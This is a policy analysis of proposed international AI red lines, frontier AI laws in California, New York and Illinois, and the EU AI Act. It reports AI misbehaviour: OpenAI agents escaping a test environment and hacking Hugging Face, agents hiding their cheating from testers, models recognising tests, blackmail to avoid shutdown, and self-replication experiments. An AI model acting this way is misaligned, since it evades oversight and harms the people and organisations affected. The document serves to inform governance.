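The two documents also cover different models. A narrow biological model might cross the Beijing line on weapons while being far from superintelligence, so the October statement would not apply to it. The Beijing list sets no limit on general capability, so it would allow a system that outperformed people at almost everything but could not do any of the five things on the list. Such a system is hard to imagine, though, because skill at AI research and hacking would presumably come with its other abilities.

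### What would count as self-replication?

Self-replication looks like the easiest red line to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes, whereas a term like "power-seeking" could cover anything from seizing control of a network to writing a persuasive answer.

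Even so, two research groups that measured self-replication reached different conclusions. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave two models control of a computer that held their own files and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B started a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90%. The researchers titled their paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

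Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, set a harder test in *RepliBench*. They divided replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting money and other resources, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 task families. It could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of a poorly secured system, but it struggled to pass identity checks or set up a lasting copy. They concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

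Both results are old by the standards of AI, and current models are far more capable. But the results differed mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Pan and colleagues asked whether a model could copy its files on a machine it already controlled, while Black and colleagues asked whether it could survive outside that machine. Negotiators would have to choose one of these tests or something in between.

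Whether a model crosses a red line on self-replication would also depend on security. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as the two in the Fudan test, and so can the model itself if it has internet access. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line because only one developer published the weights. That may be the right result if the aim is to prevent uncontrolled copies, but the line would then depend on more than the model's ability.

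Next comes the level. Suppose replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The probability that one attempt works is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. A tester who watched 100 attempts would almost certainly see no successes. Yet over 10,000 attempts the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

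To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Numbers this large are realistic in use. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. A rule that said only that a model must not be "capable of" replicating would leave unclear whether a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success counts as capable.

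The word "improve" is harder to apply than "copy" because AI companies already use models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next model. If an engineer approves a month of automated research in advance, that research may satisfy the Global Call's example, which requires human authorisation. It could still break the Beijing line, which also requires human assistance and covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Read strictly, the Beijing wording would forbid a company from having a model that could do AI research unaided. It is probably the most consequential sentence in any of the proposals, and it was written before most companies were close to having such a model.

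The OECD-hosted article proposes that policymakers, regulators and experts draw the boundary, and that the developer must then prove its system stays within it. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines think the existing network of national AI safety and security institutes could help an international body verify compliance.

### What would count as help with biological weapons?

Nobody can test this line directly, because a full test would mean letting people try to make a dangerous pathogen. Testers use substitutes, such as exams. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, wrote questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and gave expert virologists the ones that matched their specialities. The experts averaged 22% with internet access, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. If the line were "better than an expert at laboratory troubleshooting",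 a publicly available model would have crossed it in early 2025. But a high exam score doesn't show that a model can help a novice succeed in a laboratory.

A trial comes closer. Testers give the model to one of two groups and compare what each group produces. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, asking participants to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, but the same uncertainty would have much more serious consequences under a treaty that banned the model outright.

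The proposed red lines set different thresholds. The Beijing scientists wrote "substantially increase", while the Global Call's example forbids deploying systems that "facilitate" weapons development, a threshold low enough that a good chemistry tutor might slightly meet it. Both wordings need a baseline for comparison. If testers compare a new model with the current internet, the baseline includes older AI models, and each new model may add only a little. Successive models could then reach a very dangerous level without any one of them crossing the line. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoided this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. A treaty would need a similarly fixed baseline.

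The OECD-hosted article instead proposes a rule about behaviour, under which an AI system must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, even from users who try to trick it. In practice, this rule may be no more lenient than a ban on the capability, even though it allows a model to keep its knowledge of biology. The article requires the refusals to hold for essentially all human inputs, and no current safeguard comes close to that standard. Removing the dangerous knowledge might be the only way to comply.

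Choosing a judge is harder for biology than for chemistry. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites work by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in a March 2026 report began listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. That organisation has inspectors and has overseen the destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body, so governments would have to create one or rely on national institutes. The institutes' most useful test questions are often too dangerous to publish.

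### Objections and replies

Critics often object that red lines are too vague to enforce. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a fair test because the facts are unusually well documented. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later said AI that escapes its testing environment is too powerful, and by that standard OpenAI's agents crossed a line. The Beijing line on cyberattacks would apply only if the losses were "serious". The Global Call's example probably would not apply, since OpenAI had not released the agents and a model-hosting site may not be critical infrastructure.

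The OECD-hosted article concedes that "power-seeking" is vague and proposes a way to narrow the grey area. Regulators would set one boundary below which a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it clearly isn't, then work through the cases in between until few remain unresolved. Courts do something similar with words like "negligence", so vagueness alone does not rule out a red line. However, the method takes time, and new models would keep producing cases nobody had considered.

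Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model could then appear unable to do something that it would do after release. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Security Council that agents had changed their answers this summer to hide their cheating. The fifth Beijing line, against misleading regulators, would forbid such deception, but an inspector would need to detect it to enforce the line.

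Proponents answer that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who would have to show in advance that the system will stay within the line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. The regulator would then not need to catch a model crossing the line. This reply is logically sound, but developers of current language models may be unable to provide such proof; "probably they cannot", according to the OECD-hosted article. If regulators applied the standard as written, they would have to keep most frontier models off the market until someone invented a more predictable kind of AI.

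The article accepts this consequence, arguing that people should not have to bear a substantial risk of extinction because developers do not understand their own technology. The consequence is much harder to reconcile with the Global Call, whose organisers present red lines as the lowest common denominator among states and as compatible with continued safe innovation. A red line with a modest standard of proof might attract many governments but miss models that hide their abilities, while one with a nuclear standard of proof could be stricter than most compute caps. The organisers have not said which standard they want, although that choice matters more than the list of forbidden capabilities.

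Another difficulty is that capabilities come to light only in testing, so a ban on developing one can take effect only after someone has broken it. Even with tests during training, regulators would need rules for what to do when a test finds a banned capability, such as deleting the weights or storing them under guard, and the proposals contain little detail on this. Thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model before anyone discovers the capability.

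Dual use means that the same ability can serve good and bad purposes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that when the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the requests, so its staff used an open model from China instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A ban on cyberattack capabilities would have removed that option too. In biology, researchers who design vaccines likewise need much of the knowledge that a weapon-maker would want.

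The usual reply is to limit access. The OECD-hosted article would block help to "unauthorised" users, and the Global Call's cyber example forbids only "uncontrolled" release. Both would let a hospital laboratory or a security team use a powerful model under supervision. This is reasonable policy, but a rule that allows access under safeguards is closer to licensing than to a capability red line.

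Some critics fear that red lines would stop innovation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who supports red lines, answered at a UN side event in September 2025 that unregulated development is not the same as progress and that societies can choose among many paths, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. His answer holds for a red line that forbids little besides weapons, but it is less reassuring for one on self-improvement, which would affect the companies' main research method.

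### The appeals of September 2026

The campaign had set out a calendar for 2026 in which states could endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February, hold a worldwide consultation that would report at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and open treaty negotiations by December. The organisers' own account of the period mostly describes six workshops held in five countries within six months. Participants kept raising the same six subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Agreeing on these topics is considerably easier than agreeing on what level of capability to forbid in each.

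The summer's incidents led more senior officials to take up the subject. On 7 September 2026, Türk warned the UN's Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. In his *HRC63* opening statement (2026), he said that countries hosting AI, and those in its supply chains, should at a minimum agree on red lines, with independent verification. Raja's *UN* (2026), a report for the Third World Network, quotes him calling for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety.

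Türk addressed the few countries that train frontier models or make the chips for them, a much smaller group than the whole UN. An agreement among them could bind nearly every frontier developer. He did not propose a list of red lines either, but he gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both had precedents. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, and more than one lab had published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail.

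On 23 September, France convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI as that month's president of the Security Council. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that could be used for peaceful or harmful ends.

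Four people from outside government spoke. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted licensing for frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. The other three ran AI companies, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they wanted:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep them safe.
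- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, followed by ways to verify commitments, common testing standards and notification of serious incidents.
- Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and warned against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries.

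Of the three, only Amodei named a specific prohibition. It would ban the use of AI for biological weapons, but a model capable of helping with them would remain lawful. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so the ban would change little in law for most states, although a system to verify it would be new. Altman's remark about evidence is closer to what red-line campaigners want, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer. He presented it as a principle for companies to follow and did not ask the Council to make it a legal condition for training a model.

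Roytburg gives a reason for caution about these appeals. A few well-funded companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that would compete with open ones. This motive does not make the proposals wrong, but it helps explain why company leaders would be more comfortable with testing standards than with a flat ban on a capability, which they could not satisfy by spending more.

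### Washington, Beijing and the other powers

The Council's permanent members disagreed about who should write any rules. Shang and Tan (2026) describe their positions in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. France's foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism, and said capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. Britain's foreign secretary emphasised safety, transparency from companies and preparation for accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to stay between governments.

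The United States opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was already settled policy. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a Washington summit in June that governments should focus more on AI's opportunities than on restricting it. The day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

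China took nearly the opposite position on the UN's role. A year earlier, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had told the Security Council that the world urgently needed consensus on global AI governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he also praised the UN's creation of a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

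A government can support a UN process without supporting a particular prohibition, however, and China has other aims. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. One of President Xi's main requests when he visited Washington that week was for looser American controls on chip exports. These governments could see a red line that required licences or limits on open models as another export control.

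On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump nonetheless wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. Xi committed China to very little, but he did not defend leaving AI as it is.

The two governments had already begun to negotiate in private. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At a summit on 26 September, both announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The summit produced no major breakthrough on the countries' larger differences.

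If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick explanation through the channel could prevent officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel doesn't require either country to stop training a model, withdraw one or test for a forbidden capability. It resembles the incident-reporting duties in the American state laws, so the two leading AI powers have, for now, chosen like California to report incidents rather than limit capabilities.

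The United States and China had agreed on one prohibition before the campaign began. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rule restricted a use of AI rather than a capability, covered a decision neither military wanted to hand over, and required no inspections. A ban on self-improving AI would be much harder to negotiate, because companies in both countries have strong reasons to build it and inspectors could not verify compliance without seeing inside their laboratories.

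### How far have governments met the deadline?

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call demanded. They had no common list of red lines, no agreed tests and no enforcement body. The September meetings also produced neither of the two smaller steps that the campaign had said would count as progress by the end of the year: a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that opened talks on a treaty.

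On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would set a deadline almost a year after the campaign's. He argued that international oversight was necessary to keep humanity in control of the technology.

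AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to UN figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. But many of those speakers wanted access to AI at least as much as limits on it, and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, had rejected global governance of AI in principle.

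A group of willing states could go ahead without the United States. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers stayed out. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because many of the countries that joined the treaty had stockpiles to destroy, whereas very few countries have frontier models to give up. The willing states could bar dangerous models from their markets, which would matter to companies that sell worldwide, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training one.

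Guterres's proposal may be easier for reluctant governments to accept because a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything and could consist entirely of shared tests and incident reports.

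## Can the US state frontier laws stop a dangerous model?

Three American states passed binding laws while diplomats discussed red lines, but none of these laws lets an official stop a model because of what it can do. Releasing a model can still be illegal if the developer's own safety framework rules the release out, so whether a release is illegal depends largely on what the developer has promised and how easily it can take the promise back.

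### What the three laws require

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a core template that all three states share. The table compares the enacted texts: the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

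| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large ones | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers must write, publish and follow one, and review it every year | The same, with a detailed description | The same, from 2028 |
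| Report on a new model | Due by release; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
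| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties |
| Ban on training, a capability or release | None | Only for large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of costs | The same as New York |

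In early December 2026, only California's law was in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text, including its deployment ban, and replaced it with a new article. The final law also omitted the third-party audits in earlier drafts and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

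The New York and Illinois laws bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment towards the regulator's costs. The statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law gives officials the power to reject it because the model is dangerous. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

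Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but in all three states the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. Companies that only use, host or build applications on somebody else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

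### A model that gives serious help with a biological weapon

Suppose a large developer in California is about to release a model when its own tests show that the model can give a user serious help making a biological weapon.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a developer might argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks.

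If that argument fails, the developer must do whatever its framework promises for such a result. It does not have to report a dangerous test score alone to the state as a "critical safety incident," so neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour reporting deadline begins. Such an incident generally requires actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the model's weights. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

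The state may also learn of the danger if the company uses the model internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain them through a records request.

The developer has until it releases the model to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may remove details to protect public safety or trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. If the developer instead kept the model for its own researchers, it would never have to publish what it found.

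Employees who manage these risks could warn the attorney general if they reasonably believed the company was creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. SB 53 protects them from retaliation even if the company has not broken the law. But the attorney general could not use SB 53 to block the release based on that warning.

Whether the release would violate SB 53 depends on the framework:

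| What the framework promises for this result | Would releasing the model without new safeguards violate SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Never to release such a model | Yes, while the promise is in force |
| To add specified safeguards before release | Yes |
| To have senior staff review the result before deciding | No, if they reviewed it |
| Nothing, because the framework has no threshold for biological weapons | Perhaps not, although the state could argue that the framework is incomplete |

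A developer could announce that its model gives serious help with biological weapons, that its framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive, and that the chief executive has approved the release. If those statements were true and the company had followed its procedures, SB 53 would not make the release illegal. Other laws might, and victims could sue if someone used the model to cause harm.

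The answer will be much the same in the other two states. From January 2027, a developer in New York will also need its disclosure statement on file, and its framework will have to describe in detail how it handles such risks. The Illinois law takes effect in two waves, with most provisions in the first, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duty to write and follow a framework does not start until 2028, so during 2027 a developer there will have to report incidents and publish model reports before it has to write the framework those reports are supposed to reflect.

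### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A limit the company sets for itself, such as a promise to halt, becomes legally enforceable once the company puts it in the framework.

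The ban on false statements covers some promises that the duty to comply might miss. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If a company told customers in a blog post that it never released models above a certain danger level, and then released one, it could break this rule even if its official framework contained no such promise. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a sincere prediction that turned out wrong would probably not break the rule.

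Illinois also requires an annual audit to check whether developers have kept their promises. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as going significantly further than the other two states' laws. Auditors will have access to unredacted documents and will report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and whether its internal controls work. They may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie their pay to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

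An auditor might well discover that a company had released a model after promising not to. But the audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks and reporting, and that section does not set a level of safety. If the company's framework lets it release the biological-weapons model after a meeting, the auditor would check that the meeting took place. Audits are annual, so that check could come months after the release.

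The fines are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of that. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a court might find many in one release. Still, a company that expected a release to earn billions could decide to pay the fines.

A court order would be a stronger remedy than a civil penalty. SB 53 lets an employee ask a judge for an order against retaliation, but it provides only a civil penalty when a developer violates its framework. The attorney general could probably seek an order under another law, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and judges can order companies to end them. The state could argue that releasing a model in breach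 of a framework was an unlawful practice and ask a judge to stop the release. Such a case would take time, and the state would first need to know about the breach.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The dispute was over whether that rating alone required protection against the model acting outside its instructions, or only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project replied that even if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

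In September the group also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to judge than the February one, because it depends on whether OpenAI published the assessments. The February dispute shows a weakness of self-written rules, since a company can leave its promise ambiguous and then argue for the reading that permits the release.

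### What companies have promised about halting

Companies began promising to halt before the laws existed. Anthropic published a policy containing such a promise in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first framework that December. The idea spread across the industry with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and initially signed by sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Z.ai.

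Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it could adequately reduce them, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

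SB 53 makes part of the Seoul commitments compulsory. A company's framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce the risks, and a review of those measures before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally. The law requires the company to explain how it decides whether to go ahead, but does not require it to promise to halt, which is the only Seoul commitment that could determine that decision.

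Companies' own promises vary, and most are conditional. Meta made unusually direct ones in its February 2025 framework. Until it had reduced the risk, it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. Our biological-weapons model would probably meet the threshold for withholding release, so a company with that promise in its framework could not lawfully release the model in California without first making it safer.

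OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability in biology. At the "critical" level, it also required safeguards during development. OpenAI could adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it first had to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a safety case, a written argument that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and left an internal body to decide whether the argument was good enough.

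Under these promises, a developer usually adds protections to a model that can help with biological weapons and then releases it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A capability red line would forbid the release of such a model.

In its original policy, Anthropic went further than most companies by promising to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped this as a firm commitment. Anthropic instead said it would delay development if it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

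Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and it also supports a legal limit that applies to every developer. But the best-known promise to pause became much weaker when competition made keeping it a disadvantage, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 might not have applied to the old promise anyway. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirements, and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. A company can thus put its more ambitious promises in a document that the duty to comply arguably does not cover. The ban on false statements would still apply to the voluntary document, but it would not stop a company from openly changing those promises.

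### What a company must do to change its framework

Under all three laws, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's approval or an outside review, and it can weaken its thresholds. The laws set no standard for the justification, so it would apparently be enough to say that competitors have released similar models.

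Suppose the company's framework forbids releasing the biological-weapons model. The test results come back on Monday. On Tuesday the company replaces the ban with a review by senior staff, who approve the model on Wednesday, and the company starts selling it on Thursday. On a literal reading of SB 53, the company then has almost a month to publish the new framework.

A court might not accept that reading. The company must publish the framework it has to comply with, so a judge could decide that the published version stays binding until the company replaces it. Leaving the old version on the website while following a weaker one could also count as a misleading statement. But the company could avoid both problems by publishing the new framework on Wednesday, before the release.

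The 30-day rule makes it harder for a company to remove a safety limit quietly. Employees, journalists and legislators would see the change, and at release they could compare it with the published test results. A company that needed to recruit safety researchers or was negotiating with regulators might decide not to release the model. This pressure probably works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are also the ones least likely to release a dangerous model.

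### Does it matter that nobody has to approve the framework?

Critics object that a company can satisfy the law with a weak framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low bar, basically requiring a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The law also gives companies a reason to commit to less in writing, because a precise promise to halt creates a risk of penalties that a promise to "consider appropriate measures" almost entirely avoids.

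Defenders can reply that the law lets the state enforce companies' public promises, and that most leading companies had already made promises before it passed. Vague frameworks would attract criticism. Companies must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so if those standards become stricter, a company that has promised to follow them will have to do so or explain why it has stopped.

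SB 53 is more than a publishing requirement, because the state can now penalise a company that breaks a clear promise through carelessness or to save time. But the law does little to stop a company that decides to release a dangerous model and is open about doing so. Careless behaviour can also fall outside the laws if nobody anticipated it in a framework, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

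SB 53 did not cover that hack by OpenAI's agents, a gap Scott Wiener now calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One reason is that the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents took five customer datasets and whatever test answers they found. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that the company wanted the state to toughen the law.

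When California sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November, it relied on older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

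California wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the practices it is suing over, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Fines for 400 such violations would only match the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the court order may matter more than the fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

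The lawsuit partly supports the defenders of SB 53, because it treats a company's public safety assurances as enforceable in court. It also suggests that the state could enforce some of those assurances under older law. SB 53's main contribution may be to make companies put more of them in writing. If California wins, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, but only after an attack has happened.

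California's government has concluded that it needs more power. Two days after the suit, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline safety standards. Under these recommendations, developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

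These recommendations did not change SB 53. The baseline standards would matter most for the biological-weapons model, because they could require particular safeguards whatever the developer had promised in its framework. The shutdown power would work only while the model ran on the company's own servers, not after people had downloaded its weights.

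## Does any law outside the United States set a hard limit?

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest candidate. It bans some AI practices, ties some duties to a compute threshold measured in FLOP, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the market. The bans and the power to remove a model go beyond the American state laws. Whether they amount to hard limits on frontier AI depends on how the Act words them.

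### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 lists the banned practices and has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The original list had eight entries, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet.

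These entries depend mostly on how an AI system is used, and hardly at all on how capable it is. An employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of its staff, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use similar software on its customers if it puts up a notice, an example given by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The list does not mention training compute, cyberattacks or self-replication. A model that gives serious help with a biological weapon, like the one in the California example, would not breach Article 5 by doing so.

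Two newer bans come closer to a capability red line. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, added them in response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has restricted AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The European Parliament's final vote on the package was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*.

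A company may not market a system whose purpose is to produce this material. The ban also covers a system built for another purpose if it lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make the output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes.

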